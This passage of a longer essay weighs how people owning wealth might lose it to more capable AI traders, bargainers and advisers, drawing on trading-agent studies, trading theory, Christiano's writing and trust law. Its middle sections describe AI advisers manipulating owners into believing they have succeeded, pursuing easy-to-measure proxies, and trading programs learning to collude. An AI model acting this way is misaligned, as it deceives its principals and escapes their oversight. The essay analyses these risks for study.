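Agents trading real money did no better. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 agents that traded their users' cryptocurrency for three weeks in early 2026, and a later group that mostly traded simulated money. Neither group showed any skill at predicting whether prices would rise or fall, and the later group lost money and did worse than comparable retail traders.

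*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading system whose language-model versions beat the market only when the researchers replayed past data. The paper also reports that the system's simulated account gained 34.5 per cent between March and August 2026, while the market fund gained 14.4 per cent. During those months, however, the account was running on fixed fallback rules instead of the language models' judgement. It also fell further from its peak than the fund did.

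These tests cover general-purpose models using public information in markets where thousands of professionals compete. A firm with a profitable system would have good reason not to publish it. The results suggest that someone buying an index fund has little to fear from trading against today's chatbots, but someone haggling privately with one over an unusual asset has more to fear.

### From current models to superhuman ones

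The bargaining tests show that the less capable side can lose money even when both sides have the same information about the goods and nobody lies or breaks a rule. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with one model family, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the larger models got better deals in both roles. But nobody knows where a person would fall on that scale, or whether models better than today's best would keep getting better deals. Opus and Haiku also came from the same company and had similar training, and neither was trying to ruin anyone financially.

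Even a much better bargainer can take only a limited amount by haggling. If a seller would accept anything over $15 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to $25, skill can move the price only between those two figures. A perfect bargainer could take the whole $10 gain, but the other side would be no worse off than without a deal, as long as she kept to her limit. On this reasoning, a superhuman negotiator would take more than Opus did but could not take everything an owner has.

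That protection disappears if the owner's limit is wrong. The farmer who sold his field for $50,000 may have kept to his limit, but he did not know about the railway. Persuasion can also change the limit itself. An owner persuaded that a lamp is worth $1,000 will willingly pay $900. Losses from misjudging value or from persuasion are limited only by the owner's wealth, so they matter more than losses from haggling in judging what a superhuman AI could take.

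The persuasion results are hard to extend to more capable AI, because the AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote roughly 1,800 words in a 14-minute conversation, and few people could read much more than that and still reply. A more capable AI would have to gain any further advantage in other ways, such as choosing better arguments, or knowing the owner well and talking to her for years. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their AI's lead may not hold against somebody the listener already trusts. An AI that had spent years earning that trust would be in a much stronger position than theirs, but none of these experiments tested this. The longest relationship in them lasted a week and ended with a request to install an app.

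## Can an owner stay safe by refusing to trade?

Even a superhuman negotiator gets nothing from somebody who refuses to trade. The owner in Blume and Easley's betting example fell behind only because she kept betting against a rival who knew the odds. Older people who knew that their memory was failing may have kept their money by trading less. An owner who expects AIs to outwit her could likewise turn down their offers, buy a small piece of every company and leave it alone. Refusing has drawbacks, though, and she can't refuse every trade, because she has to buy food.

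### Why an offer is a warning

Someone selling a used car knows whether it breaks down, and the buyer usually can't tell. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used this market to explain adverse selection, the tendency of better-informed parties to trade only when the terms favour them, so that the less informed lose on average. ("Lemons" is American slang for bad cars.)

In his main example, put here into dollars, cars are worth anything from nothing to $20,000 to their owners, and every value is equally common. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. But if a buyer offers $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $5,000 to their owners and $7,500 to her, so she overpays by $2,500 on average. If she lowers her offer to $7,500, the owners of the best of those cars won't sell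 either, and the rest are worth an average of only $5,625 to her. At any price, the cars she gets are worth on average three-quarters of what she pays, so a buyer who works this out buys nothing.

The market would survive if the sellers were as ignorant as the buyers. Sellers would then value any car at the average of $10,000 and buyers would value it at $15,000, so any price in between would suit both. An owner therefore has much less to fear from a counterparty who knows as little as she does.

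Sometimes the buyer knows more, as the railway buyer did. The farmer could not have found out about the railway, but he could have asked why a stranger wanted his field. A neighbour extending his own farm would have had an ordinary reason to buy, but a stranger without such a reason had probably learned something the farmer didn't know.

Refusing to trade protects Akerlof's buyer from overpaying, but it also leaves her without the car. The lost gain from trade averages $5,000 per car. Akerlof counts such losses among the costs of dishonesty, because dishonest sellers drive out honest ones as well as cheating their customers. Owners can also lose money by keeping what they have, as many British landowners did when they held on to their fields through decades of falling rents.

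Akerlof notes that a merchant who can judge quality and guarantee it may earn up to the full difference between what sellers will accept and what buyers will pay. AIs could do this work for human buyers and sellers. They might take nearly all of the gain, but as long as the guarantee held, neither side would be worse off than if they hadn't traded.

### The no-trade theorem

A car can be worth more to the buyer than to the seller. When two people only bet on what something will be worth, one side's gain is the other's loss, and the case for refusing is stronger. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, asked whether a grain trader who receives a private report on the harvest should use it to speculate. They proved that he will find nobody to trade with if four conditions hold:

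- The traders have already made every deal that would benefit them all, including deals to insure against risk.
- None of them enjoys risk.
- They agree on what any piece of news would mean, though each may hear different news.
- When they agree on a trade, it is common knowledge that everyone accepts it. Everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that, after the news arrives, it is common knowledge that everybody expects to gain from some trade. Then they could all have signed a contract beforehand to make that trade if this situation arose, and to do nothing otherwise. Each would have expected to gain whenever the contract took effect and to lose nothing the rest of the time, so the contract would have benefited them all. But under the first condition, they had already made every such deal.

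Milgrom and Stokey give an example with two bettors, retold here as a bet on a harvest. Anna wins $1 from Ben if the harvest is good and pays him $1 if it is bad. A report grades the crop from 1 to 5, and both know these odds:

| Grade | Chance of this grade | Chance of a good harvest at this grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

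Anna and Ben each learn only which group the grade falls in. Anna's groups are 1–2, 3–4 and 5, while Ben's are 1, 2–3 and 4–5. Suppose the grade is 3. Anna, who knows it is 3 or 4, thinks a good harvest has a two-thirds chance. Ben, who knows it is 2 or 3, thinks a bad one has a two-thirds chance. Both would gladly bet, although the true odds are even.

Now suppose each considers what the other's acceptance would reveal. Ben would refuse at grade 1, because the harvest would probably be good. So if Anna saw "1 or 2" and Ben accepted, she would know that the grade was 2, which is bad for her, and refuse. Anna would refuse at grade 5, so if Ben saw "4 or 5" and she accepted, he would know that the grade was 4 and refuse. Anna, who has seen "3 or 4", can therefore conclude that Ben will bet only if the grade is 3. The bet is then an even gamble, and she turns it down if she dislikes risk at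 all.

Thinking only one step ahead would not have protected her. She might have asked whether Ben would accept at grade 4, found that he would, given his own information, and concluded that she could learn nothing from his acceptance. The economist Milton Harris called the result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian who wouldn't join any club that would have him as a member.

In *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, Tirole (1982) proves a similar result for markets in which people only speculate. Gains and losses in such a market add up to zero, so the traders cannot all expect to profit. He gives the example of a seminar speaker who offers to bet on a claim. Listeners who know nothing about the subject refuse, because the speaker has worked on it. Listeners who have thought of a counterexample are eager to bet, so the speaker should refuse them.

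An owner dealing with a much more capable AI is like the listener who knows nothing about the subject. She could not follow every step of the AI's reasoning the way Anna followed Ben's, but she only needs to know that it understands the asset better than she does and has no reason to trade except profit.

### Why people trade anyway

Real people speculate a great deal, and Tirole lists what has to be different for that to happen. Some traders may enjoy risk or start with different beliefs that evidence hasn't settled. Others may be irrational or buy and sell regardless of price. Some use the market as insurance, like a farmer who sells his crop before the harvest to protect himself from a fall in prices. Trading for insurance can leave both sides better off even if one knows more, while the other motives give a better-informed trader someone to profit from.

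*More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, argues that the theorem can't explain how prices form because it assumes traders can already calculate the market price. That is a fair objection to the theorem as a description of markets, but it weakens the advice against betting less, because an outmatched owner can follow that advice without calculating anything.

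An owner gets some protection by trading only at public prices, since informed traders have already pushed those prices towards what things are worth. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) shows why this protection can't be complete. If prices reflected everything that anyone could find out, nobody would pay for research, because they could learn as much from the price for free. But if nobody did any research, prices would contain no information, and the first person to do some could profit from it. The market settles in between, where informed traders earn enough to cover the cost of their research and everyone else learns only part of what they know. An uninformed trader who sees a price rise can't be sure whether somebody has good news or fewer shares happen to be for sale.

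In this model, cheaper research makes prices more informative. If AIs made research almost free and many of them competed, an owner who bought at public prices could be better protected than she is now. But Grossman and Stiglitz assume that anyone can become informed at the same cost, so informed and uninformed traders end up equally well off after the informed ones pay for their research. An AI that could get the same information far more cheaply than any human would keep the savings as profit.

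### What a forced seller pays

Dealers charge more for an asset than they pay for it, and the difference is called the bid-ask spread. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that a spread appears even if the dealer has no costs and makes no profit, because some customers know more than the dealer does.

Suppose an asset is equally likely to turn out to be worth $110 or $90. Of every 100 customers, 20 already know which. The other 80 are equally likely to buy or sell, for personal reasons such as a new job or a hospital bill. The dealer can't tell the two kinds apart. On average, 40 uninformed and 10 informed customers come to buy (the 10 is the average of 20 if the asset is worth $110 and none if it is worth $90).

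If the dealer charges $102, he loses $8 to each informed buyer, or $80 altogether. He gains an average of $2 from each uninformed buyer, which also comes to $80. At $101 he would lose money, and at $103 a rival could undercut him. The same reasoning gives $98 as the price he pays to sellers. With other proportions of informed customers, the prices are:

| Informed customers | Buyers pay | Sellers receive | Average loss of an uninformed customer | Gain of an informed customer |
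|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $102 | $98 | $2 | $8 |
| 50% | $105 | $95 | $5 | $5 |
| 80% | $108 | $92 | $8 | $2 |

An uninformed owner who has to sell when 80 per cent of customers are informed gets $92 for something worth $100 on average. The dealer hasn't cheated her and knows no more than she does. Her $8 goes to informed customers she never meets. Glosten and Milgrom note that these customers may be informed only because they interpret public information better, which is the advantage one would expect AIs to have.

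If other owners refuse to trade, the forced seller pays more. Suppose half of the 80 uninformed customers stay away. A third of the remaining customers are then informed, and each uninformed customer loses $3.33 instead of $2. If enough uninformed customers stay away, the dealer may find no price at which he can break even, and the market closes. It may stay closed for some time, because informed traders no longer reveal what they know by trading. Sellers who will take any price can keep the market open, but they bear the cost.

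Trading less often helps a great deal. An owner who buys at $102 and sells at $98 loses about 4 per cent. If all human owners did this every year and AIs avoided the loss, the human share of wealth would fall from 90 to 14 per cent in a century, according to the share formula. If they did it once every 30 years, the share would still be 89 per cent. In the model, informed traders also lose their advantage once the news becomes public, so an owner who can wait for a company's results before selling gets a fairer price. Waiting would help less against AIs that were always better at interpreting newly published information.

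### How much individual traders lose

In *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?*, Barber, Lee and colleagues (2009) measured these losses for all of Taiwan, using a record of every trade on its stock market from 1995 to 1999. Trading cut individual investors' returns by 3.8 percentage points a year, while institutions such as investment funds gained 1.5 points. Individuals' losses were equivalent to 2.2 per cent of Taiwan's gross domestic product. UC Davis' *Individuals Lose Playing the Market* puts them at $32 billion and quotes Barber describing a transfer of wealth from Taiwanese individuals to foreigners. Part of the total went to commissions and taxes rather than to better-informed traders.

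Virtually all of the individuals' trading losses came from aggressive orders, which accept a price already on offer instead of naming one and waiting. That fits Glosten and Milgrom's model, in which the customer who takes the dealer's price pays the spread. In *Makers and Takers* (2025), Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan similarly found that people who accepted existing offers on Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events such as elections, did worse on average than people who posted offers and waited.

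The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, reported in 2024 that 93 per cent of individual derivatives traders had lost money over the previous three financial years, more than ₹1.8 trillion in total. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share index. Before costs, whatever one trader gains on a derivative, another loses.

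SEBI's latest study, Patankar and Rath (2026), in *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, came out in August 2026. According to Outlook Business' *Nearly 90% Retail F&O Traders Lost Money in FY26*, 87.7 per cent of individual traders lost money in the year to March 2026, and their net losses were about ₹917 billion, roughly $10 billion. The total had been about ₹1.12 trillion the year before. (SEBI's first figure for that year, which The Week's *91pc of individual traders lose money in equity derivatives in FY25* (2025) reported, was slightly lower, at ₹1.06 trillion.)

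Total losses fell mainly because traders left. Open's *SEBI F&O Loss Study Explained* reports that the number of active traders dropped from 9.8 million to 7.9 million, while the average loss rose slightly, to about ₹117,000. Among those who had lost money two years running and kept trading, about 90 per cent lost again the next year. The argument that owners can lose property without seizure depends on losses recurring, as they did for most of these traders. But the 90 per cent figure covers only people who kept trading. The drop in active traders suggests that many others learned to stop, though regulators had also tightened the rules.

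The winners in retail derivatives trading resemble AI counterparties more than the winners in most of the earlier cases do. Outlook Money's *Nearly 88% of Retail Derivatives Traders Incur Losses Even as Participation Cools* reports that institutional trading desks using algorithms took the vast majority of the profits. Nobody forced the retail traders to trade, and nobody seems to have lied to them. They made the kind of bet that the no-trade theorem implies people should avoid.

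### Does intelligence matter among healthy adults?

If ability decides who wins such contests, the same pattern should appear among human traders. *IQ, Trading Behavior, and Performance* (2012), by Mark Grinblatt, Matti Keloharju and Juhani Linnainmaa, matched Finnish men's share trades with their scores on an intelligence test that the armed forces gave to nearly every man of draft age. It found that men with high scores picked better shares, timed the market better and got better prices. They were also less prone to the common habit of selling shares that have risen and keeping those that have fallen.

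Jay Zagorsky's *Do You Have to Be Smart to Be Rich?* (2007) followed a large group of Americans born between 1957 and 1964. Holding other factors constant, Zagorsky found that each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, but he found no reliable link between IQ and wealth. If wealth comes partly from earnings, adjusting for other factors may have hidden some of the effect of intelligence on wealth.

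The two results are compatible. The Finnish men were trading against other people, which most households seldom do. A household's wealth depends much more on what its members earn, inherit and save, so a person of ordinary intelligence can end up as rich as a genius by staying out of contests that the genius would win. This is encouraging for human owners. But the differences in ability among healthy adults are small compared with the gap between humans and AI that worries writers on the subject, and Americans of ordinary intelligence are not surrounded by geniuses trying to get their savings.

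### Owning a piece of everything

William Sharpe's *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991) explains how an investor can hold shares without competing against other traders. Passive investors hold every share in proportion to its market value, usually through an index fund, and so earn the market's return. Active investors as a group also earn the market's return, because they hold whatever the passive investors don't. An active investor can therefore beat the market only at the expense of other active investors, and after fees active investors as a group earn less than passive ones.

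Suppose the whole market is worth $100 billion. Passive investors own $40 billion, AIs that pick shares own $30 billion, and humans who pick shares own $30 billion. The market rises by 10 per cent. If the AIs make 15 per cent, the human stock pickers make only 5 per cent, but the passive investors still get 10 per cent, however intelligent the AIs are. Passive investing is one of the few defences that work without anybody having to match the AIs' ability or even notice what they are doing.

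Lasse Pedersen showed in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (2018) that Sharpe's argument assumes a market that never changes. But companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and index providers add and remove companies, so a passive investor has to trade to keep up and can lose to better-informed traders each time. A company's founders, for example, know more about it than an index fund does, and they have an incentive to sell their shares to the public when the price is too high. An owner living on her capital also has to sell some of it each year.

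How much these trades cost depends mostly on how large they are compared with her wealth. The following rates are invented to show the scale:

| Trade | Yearly loss, as a share of wealth |
|---|---|
| Selling 4% of her shares a year to live on, for 2% less than they are worth | 0.08% |
| Selling 4% a year for 8% less than they are worth | 0.32% |
| Buying new listings equal to 1% of her holdings, at prices 10% of which is overcharge | 0.1% |
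| Buying new listings equal to 10% of her holdings, at prices 20% of which is overcharge | 2% |

Selling shares to buy food costs her little, even in a market where 80 per cent of customers are informed. New listings could cost her far more if AI produced many new companies and the founders, or the AIs running the companies, were good at choosing when to sell. A loss of 2 per cent a year would match the shortfall on the structured note. Index funds could reduce the loss by waiting a year or two before buying new shares, but they might miss the best companies' early growth.

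By Sharpe's arithmetic, a passive investor is guaranteed the return on the shares she can buy, but much of the new wealth may be in firms that stay private or are too new for any index to include. Trammell put private firms at 19 per cent of American corporate capital. If those firms grew by 10 per cent a year and listed ones by 5 per cent, the listed firms' share would fall from 81 to 29 per cent over 50 years. Someone who owned the whole listed market, and never sold a share or made a bad trade, would lose nearly two-thirds of her share of corporate wealth.

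## Would hiring an equally capable AI protect the owner?

An owner who avoids every trade she can't judge misses the growth of firms that never list their shares, and even then she has to buy and sell occasionally. She could instead hire an AI as capable as the ones she deals with to judge her trades. If every owner did this, nobody would have an advantage in skill, and each owner's share of wealth might stay roughly the same.

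### Equal advisers, equal returns

The argument needs four premises, though people who make it often leave out the last:

1. AIs do all the work that makes people rich today, including investing and founding companies.
2. Every owner can get about equally good advice from AIs.
3. Owners with equally good advice earn the same rate of return.
4. Owners reinvest the same fraction of what they earn.

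If all four hold, every fortune grows at the same rate and nobody's share changes, however fast the economy grows.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes most of this argument in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an Astral Codex Ten post replying to an essay on the blog No Set Gauge. That essay relies partly on the fact that software can be copied. A rich person today may fail to hire the best scientist, who has other plans, but anyone who can pay for the computing power could run a copy of the best AI. Both writers treated fixed shares as bad news, since people who were poor when AI arrived would stay poor, but an owner who fears losing everything to AIs would find them much more appealing.

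Alexander doubts that shares would stay fixed, and one of his examples shows how much the fourth premise matters. In it, investments grow a thousandfold in the first year, and a government pays everyone $50,000 a year. Someone who invests half of the payment has $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent it all has only the next $50,000, even though they had the same income and could have had the same adviser. Alexander also thinks that voters may well tax large fortunes once nobody needs rich people to make the economy grow. Such a tax would move wealth between humans without necessarily reducing what they own together.

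Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had reached a similar conclusion a decade earlier in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), which asked why the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had so little predictable effect on the world today. His answer is that the most important resource has always been people, whom owners of capital can't fully control. Someone with 1 per cent of the world's capital receives only about 0.3 per cent of its income, because most income is wages. She also dies, and her heirs and managers want different things than she did. If AIs did all the work, her 1 per cent of capital would include 1 per cent of the AIs, and so 1 per cent of the income from their work. She could leave her fortune to an AI manager built to share her values, and copies of it could run indefinitely.

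Christiano also answers the argument that owners lose their share because newcomers always catch some of the gains. If people reliably profit from opportunities that others miss, owners can invest in the search for such opportunities. An owner with 1 per cent of the world's wealth can own 1 per cent of the AIs that do the searching. This works only if AIs are property. If AIs could keep what they earn, as Assadi, and Salib and Goldstein, propose, some of the gains would go to AIs that nobody can buy. Christiano called his conclusion plausible but far from certain, and warned that much of the world's influence might pass to machines with alien values during the transition.

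### Copying the other side's strategy

Christiano later generalized the idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposes that for any plan an AI with the wrong goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a comparable plan that would gain about as much. For example, if AIs with a tenth of the world's wealth get richer by building chip factories, humans with a tenth of the wealth can do the same.

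The name comes from game theory. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of a board, and an extra stone never hurts the player who has it. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then use the same method as if playing second. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method. Because Hex cannot end in a draw, the first player must have one, but the proof does not show what it is. An owner may likewise have a strategy that would keep her share but be unable to find it.

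Christiano made the assumption for the sake of argument and listed ways it could fail. The most important here is that a rival can still manipulate the human owner. Her adviser may be as capable as any AI it faces, but she isn't, and she gives the orders. A rival AI doesn't have to outwit the adviser if it can befriend her and convince her that the adviser is too timid. FTC staff already struggle with the same problem when they phone fraud victims in the middle of a scam. She could have her adviser screen every message before she sees it, but then she would depend on the adviser for everything she knows about the world.

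In the comments on the post, Christiano wrote that the list of failures should also include people handing their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". Even if good advisers were for sale everywhere, they would not help someone who chose a bad one.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, argued in reply that even an equally capable adviser will do worse than an AI that plans for itself, because an adviser that respects its owner's wishes also respects her mistakes. For example, she may reject a good plan because she can't understand it, so she can't copy the subtlest strategies.

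Christiano answered that the owner would ask for something more like money that she remains in control of, rather than give orders like "Start a car company". The adviser would work out how to get it, using everything that rival AIs know about which resources are valuable, and would serve the wishes she would have after thinking carefully. Another commenter, riceissa, pointed out that people often change their minds when they think carefully, so the owner as she is now may be unhappy with what the adviser does. An adviser that follows her present wishes lets her sell the house to a flatterer, while one that overrides them takes the decision away from her, even if she keeps the house.

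### Rich on paper

Christiano's *What failure looks like*, published earlier in 2019, describes how owners could lose control of their wealth while their account balances grow. Trial and error trains AIs well on goals that are easy to measure but badly on others. In one of his examples, raising someone's "wealth on paper" is easier to measure than raising their effective control over resources. Investors in his story hold shares in ever more profitable companies, and some try to use the profits to change the world, but their advisers end up manipulating them into thinking they have succeeded.

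How much this matters depends on what the owner wants. An owner who wants food, a house and medical treatment can see whether she has them. Someone who gives $10 million to protect a forest on another continent relies on photographs and reports. An adviser trained to satisfy its clients might find it cheaper to improve the reports than to protect the trees. The two owners could be doing equally well by share of wealth, so the equal-advisers argument could be right about those shares without accounting for the second owner's loss.

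Christiano expects that people really would get richer for a while, and that informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. He compares the early stages to corporate lobbying and to the usual trouble shareholders have controlling managers, both of which economies have long lived with. He fears that people could no longer correct the problem once the manipulation became too sophisticated for them to recognise.

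### What equal advice costs

Owners may not get equally good advice. In Anthropic's market for employees' belongings, people with the weaker model got worse prices and gave little sign of noticing. Trammell assumes only that people with equal budgets will get equally good advice, which leaves out most of the differences between rich and poor.

Suppose the best adviser costs $20,000 a year more than an ordinary one and adds half a percentage point to returns. The best adviser is worth hiring only for owners with more than $4 million. Everybody else does better with the ordinary adviser, but their returns are half a point lower each year, so their wealth relative to a rich owner's halves in about 140 years. Small owners could pool their money in a fund to hire the best adviser, as they do now, though they would have to trust whoever ran the fund. Pooling would not help if an AI company earned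 more by trading with its best model than by renting it out.

Even an honest AI adviser has to be paid. If humans paid AI advisers 1 per cent of their wealth every year, and the AIs kept the money and managed their own wealth for free, the human share of wealth would fall as fast as if humans lost the same amount to AIs in bad deals. Competition should push fees down towards the cost of the computing power, since a second copy of an adviser is cheap to run. If companies with human shareholders own the advisers, the fees return to humans, although mostly to the few who own many shares.

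Most owners might end up with advisers built on the same few models. Those advisers could make the same mistake on the same day, and *What failure looks like* warns of automated systems failing together on a scale from which people could not recover. The buyer's adviser and the seller's might also be copies of one model. Two loyal copies could quickly agree on a reasonable price and save both clients a lot of haggling. But if their maker earned a commission on the sale, the copies would have the same reason to recommend the sale as the brokers who sold the worse of two nearly identical notes.

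### Traders that learn not to compete

AIs may be able to cooperate without a shared maker or a single message. A small example, simplified from the model in Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, shows what traders could gain by it. The market expects an asset to be worth $100, but two traders know that it is worth $112. Every unit they buy pushes the price up by $1, and both pay the final price. One trader's profit depends on what the other does:

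| | Rival buys 3 units | Rival buys 4 units |
|---|---|---|
| Trader buys 3 units | $18 | $15 |
| Trader buys 4 units | $20 | $16 |

Buying 4 units is better whatever the rival does, so two competing traders end up with $16 each. If both bought only 3, each would make $18. Human traders would normally need an agreement to do that, which would usually be illegal.

Dou and colleagues replaced the traders with programs that learn by trial and error, using Q-learning. Each program keeps a table with a score for every trade size in every situation. After each round, it moves the score for the trade it just made 1 per cent of the way towards the sum of that trade's profit and 95 per cent of the best score in the next situation. Early on, it often trades at random to test different options, and later it almost always picks the trade with the highest score. The programs had access to the asset's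 current value and the previous round's value and price, but had no information about each other.

In 1,000 simulated markets with two such programs and little random trading, the programs' profits were about 10 per cent higher than competing traders would have made, which is about three-quarters of the way to the profits of a perfect cartel. The programs had learned to base their trades on the last price. If it had moved only moderately towards the asset's value, both kept their trades small, and if it had moved a lot, both traded heavily in the next round. When the researchers forced one program to trade too much for one round, it made more money and its rival made less. Both then traded heavily, which reduced both their profits, before they returned to small trades. When the researchers hid the last price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared.

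When there was a lot of random trading, the programs colluded for a different reason. A large trade sometimes lost heavily by chance, and the program then gave it such a low score that it rarely tried it again. After a lucky win, the program repeated the trade until the score fell to a realistic level. Both programs therefore drifted towards small trades, which happened to benefit them both. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

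The losers were mostly investors who did not respond to news about the asset, such as people who trade on patterns in price charts. In the market with little random trading, the programs made about 54 each, in the model's units, and these investors lost about 108. Competing traders would have taken roughly nine-tenths as much, so most of the loss came from the programs knowing more than the investors rather than from collusion. An owner whose own AI was one of the two traders would have gained. The simulations are therefore better evidence that AIs can end up cooperating against outsiders than that a hired AI would cooperate against its client.

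Real markets differ from these simulations. The programs took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to learn, which would take between three and 8,500 years at one round for every second that the American stock market is open. Hao Yang (2025), who discussed an earlier version of the paper at a workshop, doubted that real traders would train a program for so long, that conditions would stay the same, or that there would be enough data. Dou and colleagues reply that trading firms already train such programs in simulated markets before using them in real ones. But a program that learned to cooperate with a simulated rival might not cooperate with another firm's program. Collusion also weakened as the number of informed traders rose beyond about four, and popular shares have many more.

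Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and there was none according to the Wharton paper's own summary. The investors on the losing side lose the same amount whatever the behavior is called. The word matters a great deal for the law, though, because American competition authorities look for communication or evidence of shared intent, and these programs would leave neither.

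### Agents that compare every offer

Economists have good reasons to expect AI agents to help consumers. Many of the losses in ordinary markets come from transaction costs, meaning the trouble of finding and comparing offers, bargaining, and checking that the other side delivers. An agent that did all this almost for free would help its owner even if it were much less intelligent than the seller.

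Suppose a kettle costs shops $20 to supply, shoppers would pay up to $50, and going to another shop takes $2 worth of a shopper's time. If every shop charges $30, any one of them can raise its price to $31 without losing customers, because going elsewhere would save them only $1. Every shop can reason the same way, so the price rises to $50. The economist Peter Diamond proved a result of this kind in 1971. If each shopper's agent checks every shop at no cost, a shop charging $50 loses all its customers to one charging $49, and the price falls towards $20.

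Agents could also defeat some of the tricks that keep bad financial products on the market. For example, an agent could estimate what a structured note is worth, or find a nearly identical note that pays more interest.

The effect on people without agents is less clear. In Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example, hiding $40 of extras is profitable only if at least one guest in eight is naive. If agents warned nine guests in ten, hotels would do better to charge $5 for the extras, and the remaining naive guests would pay $100 in total instead of $120. But if the agents also found cheap parking and breakfast nearby, cutting the inconvenience of avoiding the extras from $5 to $1, hiding them would be profitable with as few as one naive guest in forty. With one naive guest in ten, competition would set the room price at $96, and that guest would pay $136, more than before anybody had an agent.

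Sellers will have AIs too. Before the study of traders, researchers found that pricing programs in simulated retail markets could also learn to keep prices high without communicating. If the kettle shops used such programs, an agent that checked all of them might find that every shop charged $50. Agents can also leak information. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, some revealed their user's budget.

An agent that compares offers is most useful when there are many offers to compare. The farmer who sold his field for $50,000 had one buyer, and he could not have learned about the railway from a list of prices. His agent would have had to discover the railway's route before he signed, while the railway company's agent tried to keep it secret.

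## What must a manager smarter than its client do, and can anyone check?

A manager makes decisions for the owner instead of only comparing offers for her, so she depends on its honesty as well as its skill. For about three hundred years, English judges have dealt with managers who know more than their clients, mostly in cases about trusts. In a trust, a trustee holds property and must use it for somebody else, the beneficiary.

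A trustee owes the beneficiary loyalty, which means acting only in her interest, and care, which means managing the property as competently as a prudent person would. A trustee can fail at one duty without failing at the other. For example, a brilliant investor may steal from the trust, and an honest uncle may put a child's whole inheritance into one bad company.

### Why courts ban conflicts of interest

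In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), Mr Sandford was trustee of the lease of Romford Market, near London, for a child who had inherited it. When the lease was about to end, Sandford asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused but let Sandford have the lease himself. When the child grew up, he sued. The judge, Lord King, accepted that the landlord had refused to renew for the child and did not accuse Sandford of fraud. He still ordered Sandford to hand over the lease and the profits, calling the trustee "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease".

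King was thinking about how other trustees would behave. If a trustee could keep a lease that a landlord had refused to a child, trustees would have little reason to argue with the landlord on the child's behalf. The record of his predecessor, Lord Macclesfield, may also have influenced him. Macclesfield had let fiduciaries invest trust money for themselves and keep the profit as long as they put the money back, and he was convicted of corruption in 1725.

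Later judges also justified the ban by the difficulty of detecting a trustee's fraud, a reason that bears directly on AI. In 1747 Lord Hardwicke cancelled a trustee's purchase of trust land, although the trustee's stand-in had been the highest bidder at a public sale. He reasoned that a trustee can conceal his own fraud, so a lack of proof means little. Lord Eldon wrote in 1803 that in most such cases "no court is equal to the examination and ascertainment of the truth". Under a ban, a judge only has to find out whether the trustee bought the property, and can ignore his motives and the price. American lawyers call this the no-further-inquiry rule.

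*Meinhard v Salmon* (1928) applied a similar standard to business partners. Walter Salmon managed a building on Fifth Avenue in New York under a 20-year lease, and Morton Meinhard had put up half the money. Shortly before the lease ended, the owner of the land offered Salmon a much larger project, and he signed without telling Meinhard. The New York Court of Appeals gave Meinhard nearly half of the new venture, by four votes to three. Salmon had taken nothing out of the old business, but he had heard of the opportunity because he managed that business, and the court held that he should have let his partner compete for it. An AI manager that saw thousands of deals a day could likewise keep the best ones for itself without any money going missing from its client's account.

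The strictest of these cases is *Boardman v Phipps*, which the House of Lords decided in 1966. Tom Boardman was solicitor to a family trust that owned 27 per cent of a badly run textile company. The trustees would not buy more shares, so Boardman and one of the beneficiaries bought control with their own money, using information they had obtained while representing the trust. They improved the company and made about £75,000, and the trust's shares gained about £47,000. Another beneficiary sued. Nobody doubted the two men's honesty, but the judges, by three votes to two, made them give up their profit because the beneficiaries had not given informed consent. The judges did let them keep generous pay for their work.

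The ban can therefore discourage deals that would help everyone. In 2005 the law professor John Langbein argued that trustees should be able to defend a conflicted deal by proving that it was in the beneficiary's best interest. He thought modern courts, with better records and wider powers to demand evidence, could uncover facts that eighteenth-century courts could not. That same year an English appeal judge, Lady Justice Arden, suggested for similar reasons that the strict rule might one day need to be reconsidered. American company law already lets directors make some conflicted deals if the terms are fair.

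Whether AI managers should face the old ban depends largely on whether courts could still uncover the truth. If managers became much better than judges at valuing assets and explaining their own conduct, Lord Eldon's doubt that courts could do so would be justified again, even with perfect records.

### Care and consent when the client cannot follow

Most American states judge a trustee's care by the prudent investor rule, which is based on a 1994 model law. The trustee has to choose risks that suit the beneficiary, spread the money widely and keep costs reasonable. A court looks at the whole portfolio and at what the trustee could have known at the time, so an AI could lose a third of a client's money in a crash without breaching its duty, or be negligent even though it earned 8 per cent.

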